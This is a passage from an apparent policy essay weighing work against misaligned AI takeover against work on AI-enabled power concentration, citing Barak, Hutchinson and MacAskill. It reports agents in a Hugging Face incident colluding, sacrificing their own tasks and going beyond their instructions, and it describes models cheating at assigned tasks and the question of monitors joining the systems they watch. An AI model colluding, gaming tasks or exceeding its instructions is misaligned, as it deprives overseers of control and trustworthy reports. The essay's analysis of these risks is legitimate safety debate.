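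Under the narrow rule, the right measures depend on the danger. Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, so getting good tools to hospitals and small businesses matters at least as much as blocking hackers. The balance is less clear in biology. Stopping models from answering dangerous questions would give governments time, which they should use to screen DNA orders and prepare faster vaccines. Barak wants research into how to verify a pause, but points out that a pause could entrench today's leading companies, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entrenched the states that had already tested a bomb.

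AI takeover may be hard to measure before it happens, so a rule like Barak's, which asks for measurable risks, could permit restrictions against hackers and virologists while forbidding most of those aimed at misaligned AI. Barak answers that current models show "bounded misalignment", meaning that they misread instructions or cheat at their assigned task but don't secretly pursue an unrelated goal. On this view, AI monitors should be able to watch other AI systems without joining them, and developers should see warning signs before anything worse develops.

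The Hugging Face incident partly supports this, since the agents were mostly trying to pass the test they had been set. But they also cooperated, sometimes at the expense of their own tasks, which is close to the collusion Barak considers unlikely. The incident also suggests a way to fix the rule, because investigators could count the agents and messages involved. A restriction that took effect when such behaviour passed a set level in testing would be narrow and aimed at takeover, as long as the developer did not control the measurements.

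### Does fighting concentration spread dangerous technology?

Some people who worry about misaligned AI expect most work against power concentration to do more harm than good. They think it will spread technology that can be used for attack as well as defence, and that nobody will be able to defend against the attacks. They also see little need for such work, since large companies and governments are already spending heavily to make AI as widely available as possible.

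This is the first premise in reverse, and it holds for some measures. Releasing the weights of a model with expert virology skills would be a serious mistake even if it weakened a would-be dictator. But much of the work against concentration of power doesn't spread dangerous capabilities. Examples include laws against using AI to spy on political opponents, audits for secret loyalties, and whistleblower protections. A legislature can also get a strong model for its oversight staff without anyone publishing the weights.

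People who make this objection already count cross-effects in one direction. To be consistent, they would also have to count the power that closed weights and chip controls concentrate. Barak opposes reserving the best models for a chosen few, and argues that a system reliable enough for national security or for training its own successor should be reliable enough to offer to the public with good monitoring. Barak grants that a billion users would attack a system in different ways, but adds that failures are more likely to go unnoticed when the system isn't public.

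### Losing focus on misalignment

Another worry is that people who set out to prevent an AI takeover will drift into working on politics. Hutchinson writes for longtermists, who give great weight to effects on the very distant future, and has noticed many of them shifting their focus from human extinction to extreme power concentration. Extinction plainly lasts, but most attempts to shape the distant future stop having an effect, often within years, and the effects of a dictatorship might fade too. Although many measures help with both risks, choosing to study misalignment still means giving up the chance to study something else.

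Hutchinson thinks some of the reasons for the shift are sound. AI models understand what people want better than many expected ten years ago. Progress has been fast, but gradual enough for people to see what is coming and plan to control it. The US government also seems less respectful of the separation of powers. Other explanations have little to do with which risk is greater. The struggle over OpenAI's board drew attention to the pursuit of power by AI companies, and it is easier to build a coalition around concentrated power than around extinction, because more people find it plausible. Hutchinson now gives non-extinction risks somewhat more priority than before, but is unsure how much of this change comes from deferring to prevailing opinion.

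That was in May 2026. The Hugging Face incident two months later weakens the first sound reason, because the agents understood the limits of their instructions and many of them went beyond them anyway.

MacAskill answered that the shift is a correction. By his estimate, AI safety still gets perhaps 10 to 100 times as much money and labour as AI-enabled power concentration, after adjusting for quality. He also disputed the contrast with extinction, because he expected humans to survive in most futures where AI disempowers them. In his view, both risks are therefore about who guides the future. Other commenters thought extinction much more likely after an AI takeover. If they are right, some of the contrast remains.

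Counting cross-effects doesn't require moving any of the budget, whoever is right about how to spend it, so a team that spends everything on preventing takeover can go on doing so. But it would have to estimate how each proposal would affect the distribution of power, and drop a proposal when a slightly less effective one would do far less harm. That takes some time, and opponents of regulation will sometimes exaggerate the harm to block a measure they dislike for other reasons. A few minutes' thought would usually be enough for a cheap technical fix. A proposal to put one organisation in charge of all frontier AI deserves much more, even from people who care only about misalignment, because they would be relying on that organisation to stay careful once nobody else could force it to.
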